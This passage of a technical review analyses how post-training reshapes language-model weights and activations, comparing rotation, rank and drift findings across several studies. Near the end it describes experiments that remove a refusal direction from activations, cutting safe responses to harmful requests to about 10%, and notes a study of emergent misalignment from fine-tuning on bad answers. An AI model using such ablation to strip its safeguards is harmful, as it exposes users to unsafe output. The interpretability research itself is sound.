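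Their next claim, that updates favor low-curvature directions, is an inference. The KL limit allows the weights to move further where curvature is low. If the curvature is 100 times lower, they can move 10 times further for the same KL divergence. But the limit doesn't push updates toward those directions. The natural gradient's factor F⁻¹ would, but PPO and GRPO don't include it.

For plain policy gradients, the mathematics suggests the opposite tendency. The slope of the reward along a weight direction is the average of each answer's advantage times the slope of its log-probability. The curvature along the same direction is the average of that log-probability slope squared. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

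|slope of the reward| ≤ (root-mean-square advantage) × √curvature

Lowering the curvature 100-fold therefore lowers the largest possible reward slope 10-fold. Adam's rescaling partly offsets this, so real training could go either way.

Measuring curvature could settle the question, but Zhu and colleagues use only a proxy, principal weights, citing earlier experiments in which disturbing these weights sharply reduced a model's reasoning performance. Those experiments make it plausible that principal weights have high curvature, but rounding still affects which of them appear to change.

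The third gate is the rounding already described. In their account, rounding hides small changes in the weights that training tends not to move, which makes the bias of the first two gates look like sparsity.

### Do SFT and reinforcement learning rotate weights differently?

Zhu and colleagues measured rotation in three sets of models: an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that went through SFT and then RLVR, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the long reinforcement learning run, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that others had trained separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning. RLVR rotated the leading singular subspaces only slightly and left the singular values almost identical. SFT rotated the subspaces much more and also changed the singular values more.

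They also found the RLVR pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning to act as agents, on tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping, and in Llama models trained with DPO and with SimPO, a similar preference method that needs no reference model. The theory's proof applies to training steps on the model's own samples, so it doesn't explain the pattern in the DPO and SimPO models, which learned from a fixed set of answers.

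A simpler explanation for all these cases is that the updates are small. Altaf found that SFT changed the weights of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by 9.8% of their overall size, while the DPO and reinforcement learning stages each changed them by less than 0.5%. By Wedin's theorem, a twentyfold difference in size is enough to explain a large difference in rotation. The two 14-billion-parameter models had similar accuracy in mathematics, but their updates may have differed in size.

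Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) report a conflicting result in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. They trained Llama and Qwen models to play a card game where players combine four numbers to make 24, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning (PPO). The singular values hardly changed, but the rotations were large. They followed the same curve in both stages, starting at 25–30° and rising towards 90°.

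The curves may coincide because PPO began from the SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues' formula compares a fine-tuned model with the base model. If they also used the base model as the reference for the reinforcement learning curve, that curve includes all the rotation from SFT, and the two curves would match even if PPO caused no further rotation.

The metric may explain why the angles are so large. Zhu and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the leading singular vectors, while Jin and colleagues kept all the vectors. On at least one side of the matrix, a complete set of vectors spans the whole space, so the angles there are zero however training changed the weights. On the other side, the calculation sorts the angles by size, so the first angle need not belong to the leading singular vector. If Jin and colleagues instead compared vectors one at a time, angles near 90° would be normal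 for the weakest directions, because their singular values are so close together that almost any update mixes those directions.

Directions can also differ when the angles are equal. Jin and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of the reinforcement learning model with those of the SFT model, then tested the modified model on a version of the game with changed card values. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and the Qwen model's from 19.8% to 19.0%. At least in the Llama model, the directions after the two stages differed enough to affect accuracy.

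### Scaling and coordinated rotation

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, a study first posted in September 2025, describe supervised post-training with a simple formula. If W = UΣVᵀ before training, then afterwards

W′ ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

α scales all the main singular values by the same factor, and Q rotates the input and output directions in the same way. The tests covered instruction-tuned models and models trained to imitate long written-out reasoning, but not models trained with reinforcement learning. In the reasoning models, one type of attention matrix had a larger scaling factor than the rest.

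The formula can be reconciled with the larger changes Zhu and colleagues found after SFT. They measured the total change in the singular values relative to their original size. Multiplying every singular value by 1.05 counts as a 5% change on this measure, even though the shape of the spectrum stays the same. The same change can therefore look like distortion to one group and uniform scaling to the other. Both groups analysed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

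Uniform scaling changes a matrix along its existing directions, and most of the change is along the strongest ones. Multiplying the toy matrix by 1.1 adds 0.3 along the leading direction and 0.1 along the other, so the leading direction accounts for 90% of the squared change. This need not reflect anything the model learned, because many optimizers apply weight decay, which multiplies every weight by the same number slightly below 1 at each step. Weight decay alone would scale all the singular values down equally.

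Coordinated rotation is also less surprising than it seems. Let aᵢⱼ be the part of ΔW that connects input direction j to output direction i. For a small update, the rotation between directions i and j splits into two parts:

- The part that input and output directions share is proportional to (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ − σⱼ).
- The part in which they differ is proportional to (aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ).

For a random update, the two numerators have the same typical size. If two neighbouring singular values are 1.00 and 0.98, the shared rotation is typically about 100 times larger than the difference. A large weight matrix has many such neighbours, so almost any small update will rotate most input and output directions together.

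He and Cao compared their results with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which share an architecture but differ in their pretraining data, and found no common scaling factor between the two. However, Altaf found that the difference between these models is about as large as the weights, whereas typical instruction tuning changes the weights by 1–13%. A random update the same size as the actual post-training update would be a fairer comparison.

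They also argue that post-training depends on abilities from pretraining because it only rotates directions that pretraining formed. But if a set of directions spans the whole space, every other complete set is a rotation of it, including the set from a model with random weights. The formula therefore doesn't show that post-training reuses directions from pretraining unless the rotation is small or has some other special structure.

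### How concentrated are the updates?

An update that follows a few main directions should have a low rank, meaning that it uses few independent directions. But fine-tuning updates use nearly all the available directions to some degree, so researchers rely on less strict measures, which give conflicting results.

Altaf fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 instruction examples and compared five measures of rank. They all use the singular values of ΔW. The square of each singular value is that direction's "energy". The baseline is the difference between two random initializations of the same model, which contains no learned structure. The table gives each measure as a share of the highest possible rank, averaged over the matrices:

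| Measure | SFT update | Random baseline | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions with at least 1% of the largest singular value | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 53.7% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

By the first measure, the update looks almost like noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction. The toy matrix has energies of 9 and 1, so its stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.1 out of 2, while a simple count of directions gives 2 out of 2. Measures lower in the table give more weight to the strongest directions.

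Both descriptions of the update are correct. Its strongest direction contains 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy is spread across many weaker directions. The count also depends on an arbitrary threshold. Raising the threshold from 1% to 10% lowers the count to 79% for the update and 96% for noise.

Altaf then repeated the training on this model and on SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, using the same number of tokens from other data. One control used Wikipedia articles with the words in scrambled order. For DPO, another control swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn.

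| Training | Stable rank, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Shuffled words | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| DPO | 5.3% | not run |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped | 5.5% | not run |
| Random baseline | 43.6% | 35.4% |

Instruction tuning did not produce unusually concentrated updates compared with ordinary training on Wikipedia or code. The two DPO updates have almost the same concentration, although the model from the real run preferred the chosen answer in 65% of new pairs and the control model did so in 51%, which is chance level. Training on shuffled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated updates. Altaf could not explain this result, but it means that concentration can't be taken as a sign that post-training changes a model along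 a few meaningful directions.

The directions of the updates are more informative than their concentration. The cosine similarity between the updates of two real DPO runs was 0.084, compared with 0.040 between a real run and the control trained on the same pairs. The preferences may explain part of this difference, but the two real runs also shared 16% of their training pairs, and there was only one control run.

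Thirteen pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern, with updates whose stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Rounding makes the smallest updates hard to interpret. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the stored weights did not change, and only 13% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding errors alone could produce. In the reinforcement learning stage, those figures were 52% and 3%.

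The weight difference between two models can have a lower stable rank than noise even when neither model descends from the other. The main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model was unrelated to the SFT model, with a cosine of 0.00 between their weights. The difference between them still had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise, much like a real update.

Comparing the rank of W before and after training, without isolating ΔW, reveals even less. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, real post-training changed the effective rank of W by 0.13%. Altaf added a random update of the same size to the base model. This changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. With an update that had the real singular values but random directions, accuracy fell to 5.8%. The real update produced a working assistant that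 scored 64.5%. Its directions must therefore be very different from random ones, even though the spectrum of W is nearly the same after either kind of update.

### Rotation compared with random updates

None of these rank measures compares the directions of ΔW with those of W. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind for models of satellite images and included a random baseline. They averaged the squared cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the 32 leading singular directions before and after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means the subspace did not change.

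For seven models fine-tuned to identify crops, they replaced each real update with a random one of the same size:

| Layers | Real update | Random update of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Feed-forward | 0.37 | 0.72 |

In six of the seven models, fine-tuning disturbed the leading directions more than random changes would have. The simplest version of preference, in which fine-tuning mainly strengthens those directions, does not hold in these six, because such an update would have disturbed them less. The seventh model did not show this pattern, but its matrices were so narrow that 32 directions made up a quarter of the space.

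The extra rotation could occur because real updates are more concentrated than random ones, even if training didn't target the leading directions. The limit that Wedin's theorem places on rotation rises with the update's largest singular value. If an update has the same total size as a random one but a stable rank 4.5 times lower, its largest singular value is about twice as large, so the theorem allows more rotation.

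These results may not carry over to language models, because the crop updates averaged about 90% of the size of the original weights, far more than in typical instruction tuning. Turkoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned three models of ordinary photographs. These models' weights changed by only about 5%, and their leading subspaces scored about 0.99. The most stable model still scored above 0.93 when the researchers varied the learning rate almost a hundredfold, so its stability was not simply a result of too little training.

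A stricter test for language models would compare real updates with random ones like those Altaf used to damage the Qwen model, which have the real updates' singular values but random directions. This would control for both the size and the concentration of the updates. If the real updates put more of their energy along the leading directions of W than the random ones do, that would be direct evidence that post-training preferentially changes the weights along those directions.

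## Activations before and after post-training

Running the same text through a model before and after post-training gives two activations for each token at each layer. The difference between them, δ, is the token's representation drift. This drift corresponds to the divergence between two species, and the base model's principal components correspond to the eigenvectors of G. For activations, the preference claim is that drift lies mainly along the base model's leading principal components.

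How far activations drift depends on the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared several models with 20 versions of each that were fine-tuned on the word game Taboo. Activations moved roughly 3 to 5 times further on Taboo prompts than on neutral ones. Measurements on ordinary web text can therefore miss much of what post-training changed.

### Drift after SFT

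Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, studied Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had already gone through instruction tuning. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, each on one task. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling (writing structured commands for other software) had 50. Chopra then recorded the drift on held-out examples of the same task and extracted its principal components. The table gives the share of the drift's variance along the leading one:

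| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Tool calling | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| School mathematics | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |

To interpret these components, Chopra used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to a recognizable concept. Another language model sorted the features closest to the main axes of drift into seven categories. At layer 22, the largest category in all four tasks was "collateral", which covers features incidental to the task, such as random trivia. For mathematics, it included 7 of the 10 closest features. At layer 7, collateral features tied with formatting features for the largest category in two tasks and were not the largest category for refusal.

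The category is partly a catch-all, because Chopra told the sorting model to use it for any feature that seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities. Even so, the main axis of drift may have little to do with the trained behaviour. Similarly, the rainbow fish's main axis of divergence was body size, but their adaptation to still water was in body shape.

Chopra also subtracted the average drift before extracting the components, so they leave out any shift that all tokens share. Suppose one token moves by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1). The first axis accounts for 90% of the squared movement, but subtracting the average of (3, 0) leaves only movement along the second.

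The average cosine between activations before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.96 in every task and layer. This is weak evidence of stability, because even unrelated questions can have average cosines above 0.90. The sparse autoencoder's features changed much more, with a cosine as low as 0.56 at layer 22.

### Drift during reinforcement learning

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and analysed 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. They trained one autoencoder per layer on activations from all the checkpoints, because separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would have learned different dictionaries of features. They defined a feature's drift as the change in its average activation.

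Only about ten features changed substantially. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that grew weaker respond to connecting text and to the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Other reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar drift, with an average correlation of 0.42 between algorithms.

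The largest drift of any feature rose from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer. Any weight update should cause some growth with depth, because each layer adds its own change to those from earlier layers. If all 28 layers contributed independent changes of equal size, the total at the last layer would be twice the total at layer 6. The largest drift grew 4.6-fold, but a proper baseline would require a random update to the same model.

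The autoencoder also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of the drift could be in that part, so more than ten directions may have changed.

Du, Tang and colleagues also gave the model before reinforcement learning a few worked examples in its prompt. The resulting shift in its features correlated at 0.46 with the drift from reinforcement learning. This is evidence for reuse, because a prompt could already move the activations partly the way training did. It doesn't show how much of the model's ordinary variance lies in that direction.

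### Concentrated drift can follow a minor axis

In the toy example from the first section, activations have a variance of 4.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). If fine-tuning moved every token's activation by some multiple of (1, −1), that direction would hold all of the drift but only 10% of the original variance. Neither Chopra nor Du, Tang and colleagues compared the drift with the starting model's principal components, so neither tested preference.

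A direct test would calculate the share of drift along each of those components. If vᵢ is the i-th component and λᵢ is the variance along it, the share is

sᵢ = average of (vᵢ·δ)² / average of ‖δ‖²

If post-training changes activations preferentially along the leading components, sᵢ should rise with λᵢ across the whole ranking, as divergence rose with mutational variance in fly wings. It should also rise more steeply than under random weight updates of the same size. Later layers amplify any disturbance more along some directions than others, so random updates could also shift activations along the leading components, much as genetic drift spreads populations along gmax.

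A limited search found no published study that makes this comparison with a random-update control. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) comes closest. It plots the path of a model's activations from a prompt to a truthful or a sycophantic answer, always using principal components computed from the base model. After reinforcement learning, the paths stayed largely within the region that the base model's activations occupied. After SFT, they moved to a different region, and reinforcement learning after SFT did not return them to the original one.

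These plots are consistent with reinforcement learning favoring directions set in pretraining, but a small update in any direction would also leave the paths in the original region. The plots would not show movement perpendicular to their components. Because the coordinates were standardized to equal variance before the components were computed, the axes reflect correlations between coordinates more than how much each one varies.

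*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses a measure called the PCA shift, which compares the average position of the activations along two principal components before and after training. It measures how far the activations moved within the plane of those two components, but not what fraction of the total movement lies in that plane. A shift of 5 units within the plane gives the same score whether the total shift is 5 units or 50.

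In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice. Fine-tuning shifted activations on unrelated evaluation prompts in directions similar to the shifts on the training prompts. The directions were more similar for evaluation prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning.

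This correlation fits the theory of Awasthi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning also changes outputs that share tangent directions with the training examples. The principal components in this analysis came from the training prompts and from the drift itself. The result therefore shows that drift generalizes along shared directions, but not that those directions dominate the model's activations in general.

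As the second section showed, a linear layer learns fastest from the input directions that vary most. *ZO-Act* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In three attention matrices at different depths, the leading direction of the initial activations captured a clear part of the gradient, and the leading 32 captured more. This pattern concerns only the inputs that an update responds to, so it doesn't imply that activations move along their own leading directions.

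### Outlier tokens and the largest component

The leading principal component can also be a poor summary of how a model's activations vary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the principal components of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on 65,705 activations from 88 articles. The leading component accounted for 5% of the variance at the input, 93% at layers 3 to 5 and 64% at the last layer. After the final normalization step, which rescales each activation, it accounted for 6%. In untrained copies of the model, it never accounted for more than about 5%.

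The likely cause is massive activations, which are very large values that appear in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Suppose 1 token in 100 has an activation of length 100 along one direction, and the others have activations of length 3 spread over many directions. The first direction then accounts for about 92% of the variance, although the activations of the other 99% of tokens hardly vary along it.

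Outlier tokens could also explain why drift in early layers is concentrated in so few directions. Suppose 2% of tokens have activations of length 1,000 and the rest have activations of length 20. If fine-tuning changes the outliers by 1%, all in the same direction, and the other tokens by 5%, in many directions, the direction of the outliers' change accounts for two-thirds of the drift's variance. Chopra's results at layer 7 could therefore come partly from small relative changes to a few tokens. Repeating the analysis without outliers, or after rescaling every activation to the same length, would test this.

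The directions in which a model's activations vary most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for its answers. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten leading (highest-variance) components of a model's activations. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23% in Pythia-1B and from 97% to 16% in OLMo 2 7B. Removing the leading components instead had little effect. A change along the highest-variance direction could therefore affect behaviour less than a smaller change along another direction.

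### Do the main axes persist?

As with G, the base model's principal components help predict a whole post-training run only if they persist through its early part. The covariance of a model's activations can also change in size, shape and orientation.

Li and colleagues followed its shape. They recorded the last token's activation at the last layer for 15,000 web texts, then computed the effective rank

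RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of variance along component i. In the toy example, shares of 90% and 10% give an effective rank of 1.4, while equal shares would give 2.

Effective rank is higher when the variance in a model's activations is spread over more directions. During the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Pythia models, it fell briefly, then rose two- to threefold and finally fell again. During the post-training of Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with checkpoints from every stage, effective rank rose steadily through SFT and DPO, then fell steadily through RLVR.

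If RLVR strengthened the leading components, we would expect concentration. Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a preference for dominant directions. In a simplified linear model trained by gradient descent, each direction grows in proportion to its current strength, so dominant directions take up more of the new information. But variance also spreads out during one phase of this model's training, so the theory doesn't settle what will happen in post-training.

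Effective rank doesn't depend on the directions of the components. If the two toy axes swapped variances, the rank would still be 1.4, although the leading component would have turned by 90°. The measure is also sensitive to a single dominant component. If one component in a 768-dimensional model holds 93% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, effective rank is 2.1. It rises to 2.7 if the large component's share falls to 90%, even if nothing else about the activations changes.

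*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) shows that variance can shift without erasing information. It trained small networks on artificial prediction tasks with known exact solutions, then post-trained them on new objectives. The share of variance devoted to the original information fell by up to a factor of 1,000, but the part of that information needed to predict the next token remained readable at more than 90% of its original level in every transformer trained without weight decay. A falling effective rank is therefore weak evidence that RLVR removed anything from the model.

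Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, measured how much the subspace spanned by the leading principal components rotated during training, by averaging the principal angles between the subspaces before and after. The average angle was consistently small after reinforcement learning and much larger after SFT. The individual variances also changed less after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

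The leading component alone can also be stable under SFT. In the Llama 3 8B experiment, *ZO-Act* found that the leading activation direction hardly changed over three epochs (passes through the training data) of full fine-tuning. This is unsurprising if that direction holds most of the variance, as in Pythia, because the other directions have too little variance to displace it.

### Truthfulness, refusal and other features

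Whether the main axes rotate doesn't determine whether a feature survives or keeps its role. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2–3%. The base model's dictionary therefore describes the chat model almost as well as it does the base model.

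Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two models, 13–17% of all tokens. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and doesn't create new ones. This supports reuse of pretrained features, but they chose the most changed tokens and did not measure how many features a random disturbance of the same size would switch on or off.

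They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B's chat version from base-model features. This direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the real one. Removing this rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. The 64 features that responded most in the base model gave a cosine similarity of 0.34, and removing that direction only cut safe responses to about 70%. The two sets shared only five features.

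A cosine of 0.51 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the dictionary has 65,536 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Even if the features were random directions, the 64 closest to the refusal direction could together reach a cosine of about 0.5. Galichin and colleagues chose features by how they responded rather than by closeness, so the cosine expected by chance is lower, but they did not measure it. The effect on behaviour is stronger evidence that the rebuilt direction is related to refusal.

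The study by Du, Li and colleagues described in the first section found that post-training preserves the truthfulness direction but changes the refusal direction. A classifier built on the truthfulness direction of Llama 3.1 8B Base separated true from false statements in two post-trained versions, with accuracy within four percentage points of classifiers built on those versions' own directions. Adding the base model's direction to the activations also changed the post-trained models' true-or-false answers as effectively as adding their own.

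For refusal, they added a direction to make the model refuse harmless requests, or removed it to make the model answer harmful ones. The SFT model and Meta's Instruct model are separate descendants of the same base model. The table gives the share of requests that each refused:

| Intervention | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, no intervention | 1% | 0% |
| Adding the model's own direction | 100% | 100% |
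| Adding the base model's direction | 85% | 8% |
| Harmful requests, no intervention | 99% | 98% |
| Removing the model's own direction | 79% | 1% |
| Removing the base model's direction | 99% | 95% |

The base model's refusal direction still caused refusals in the SFT model but had almost no effect on the Instruct model. But adding the SFT model's direction made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing it cut refusals of harmful ones to 36%. Two models with separate post-training thus ended up with related refusal directions that differ from the base model's. Something in the base model may have led both to this result, or similar training data may have.

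The comparison with truthfulness is not entirely fair, because Du, Li and colleagues took each model's refusal direction from the layer and token position where it worked best. If the best layer differed between models, the directions could have low cosine similarity even if training had changed neither layer much.

They also copied activations that represent facts from one model into another. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but copying in the other direction often failed. So post-trained models can still use the old representations of facts, but they have also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

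### Tests of the lazy regime

In the lazy regime, where the tangent kernel hardly changes, a linear approximation around the starting weights predicts the trained model:

z_lin = z₀ + J(θ − θ₀)

z₀ contains the starting model's logits, J contains their slopes with respect to the weights, and θ − θ₀ is the total change in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues computed this linear approximation for pairs of published models and measured the KL divergence between it and each trained model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

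| Starting model | Trained model | Method | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 |
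| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | DAPO | 0.052 |

The two models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base give the cleanest comparison. A divergence of 0.042 means that, on a geometric average, the linear approximation gives the trained model's tokens about 4% less probability than the trained model does. A divergence of 17.95 means it gives them about 60 million times less, so the approximation fails completely for SFT.

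The small values for reinforcement learning should be compared with a simpler baseline, the starting model itself. If training barely changed a model's outputs, the starting model would also approximate the trained one well, without any linear correction. Nguyen and colleagues don't make this comparison, so their figures don't show how much of the change the linear approximation captures.

They also measured the kernel itself in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the feed-forward layers and 256 examples. For each pair of examples, they divided the change in the kernel entry by the entry's starting value. These relative changes clustered near zero after reinforcement learning but were much larger and more varied after SFT.

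A constant kernel is a condition for the theory of preference to apply, but it isn't evidence of preference. For that, one must also know whether the model learns faster along the kernel's leading eigenvectors. Nguyen and colleagues use a score for the overlap between the kernel K and a list of target outputs y:

overlap = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

With the two-output kernel from the second section, the score is 0.99 for targets along the leading eigenvector (1, 1) and 0.11 for targets along (1, −1). In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, making some digits rarer in pretraining lowered the overlap for those digits and delayed learning them by reinforcement learning. The kernel could explain the delay, but so could the model rarely guessing those digits and therefore rarely earning a reward for them. The paper's results for language models concern easy and hard problems and include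 no measurements along individual kernel eigenvectors.

### Larger updates break the approximation

SFT usually changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and Nguyen and colleagues did not control for this. If an update doubles in size without changing direction, the leading error in the linear approximation of the logits quadruples. The KL divergence grows with the square of that error when the error is small, and so with the fourth power of the update's size, but grows closer to linearly with the error when the error is large.

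The two divergences for Qwen3-8B-Base differ by a factor of about 430. Under these scaling rules, an SFT update between 5 and 20 times larger than the reinforcement learning update could produce the whole difference. Altaf found a ratio of about 20 in OLMo 2 1B. The difference in update size could also explain the larger principal angles and kernel changes after SFT.

It may also explain why researchers disagree about whether SFT is lazy. Li and colleagues interpret the rise in effective rank during SFT as evidence of lazy training, and Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found SFT to be nearly lazy. The two SFT models that Nguyen and colleagues tested had learned to imitate long written-out reasoning, which probably required larger updates than the fine-tuning in that earlier work.

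*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence that limiting how far SFT moves a model from its starting point makes SFT more like reinforcement learning. It measured how well activations separate examples of concepts related to a model's values and safety. SFT reduced the separation for some concepts, while RLVR largely preserved it. SFT with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model fell between the two.

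Reinforcement learning can also leave the lazy regime. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to fail. To test whether SFT and reinforcement learning differ in more than update size, one could shrink an SFT update to the size of a reinforcement learning update and repeat the measurements.

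## Training experiments that force or forbid a direction

Comparing checkpoints shows which directions a model moved in, but researchers have to intervene in training to test whether it could have learned as much by moving in others. If the geometry of the pretrained weights steers training, changing that geometry should change the update. If learning depends on certain directions, blocking them should slow it down. Biologists run the same kind of test when they select against the main axis of genetic variance.

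### Rotating layers without changing the model

In an attention layer, one matrix produces vectors that a later matrix takes as input. If the first matrix is changed to rotate these vectors and the second is changed to undo the rotation, the model's outputs stay the same. Zhu and colleagues made this change in layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base. In layer 20 they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. They then trained the altered model with RLVR and recorded which stored weights changed.

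Two runs from the unaltered model changed many of the same weights. When one of the runs started from the altered model instead, the overlap fell to chance in layers 20 and 25 and stayed high in the other layers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained geometry causes updates to concentrate in certain weights.

The result rules out one alternative, that training favours certain positions in a matrix whatever weights are stored there. But the rotation preserves the geometry in question. A rotated matrix has the same singular values, and its singular vectors have the same functions in new coordinates. Only the way each direction is spread over individual weights changes.

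For example, strengthening the leading direction of the toy matrix by 0.1 changes all four weights by 0.05. After a 45° rotation of its input coordinates, the matrix still has singular values of 3 and 1, but the same strengthening changes two weights by 0.07 and leaves the other two unchanged. Plain gradient descent would change the model's behaviour identically in both versions, because rotating the coordinates also rotates the gradient. The positions of the changed weights would still differ, even if training favoured no singular direction. Shuffling the heads only moves the weights, and their updates move with them.

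A fairer test would use unrounded weights and undo the rotation before comparing the updates. If the overlap then returned, the two runs would have made the same change in different coordinates.

### Training only some of the weights

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues allowed RLVR to change only selected weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The principal weights, as defined earlier, made up half of the total. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

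| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because both runs could change the same number of weights. The run that trained non-principal weights scored about 1.5 points higher. Most of that gap at 500 steps comes from one benchmark, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Without AIME 2024 the gap is 0.6 points, and on another benchmark the run that trained principal weights scored slightly higher.

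Training only the principal weights was slower, but after 500 steps it had reached the accuracy that training the non-principal weights reached after 320. A higher learning rate might have closed the gap, but Zhu and colleagues list only one learning rate for these runs.

They also tracked the KL divergence from the starting model. It stayed closest to that of the unrestricted run when only non-principal or small weights could change, and rose slowly when only principal weights could. This is hard to reconcile with their theory that principal weights have high curvature. The optimizer, AdamW, moves most weights by similar distances, so high curvature should have made the outputs change faster. Rounding may explain the discrepancy. If the model runs in bf16 during training, small changes to large weights are rounded away and don't affect its outputs.

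### Adapters that start on chosen directions

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows more direct control over directions. It freezes W and trains an update ΔW = BA. Each of the r rows of A is an input direction, and the matching column of B is the output direction it maps to. Ordinary LoRA starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B.

PiSSA and MiLoRA, two variants of LoRA, initialize A and B from the singular value decomposition of W. PiSSA uses the r singular directions with the largest singular values, and MiLoRA uses the r with the smallest. Both subtract the initial product of A and B from the frozen matrix, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

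Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA under RLVR at three ranks and three learning rates, training for 200 steps. PiSSA had no clear advantage, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA was more stable. A smaller comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same result. They attribute the collapses to forcing RLVR into directions it avoids.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, tested more than a dozen methods on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The main comparison used one learning rate for every method, 0.00001, and rank 32 for the adapters. These are some of the average accuracies after 1,024 steps:

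| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 40.5% |
| Full training | 44.9% |
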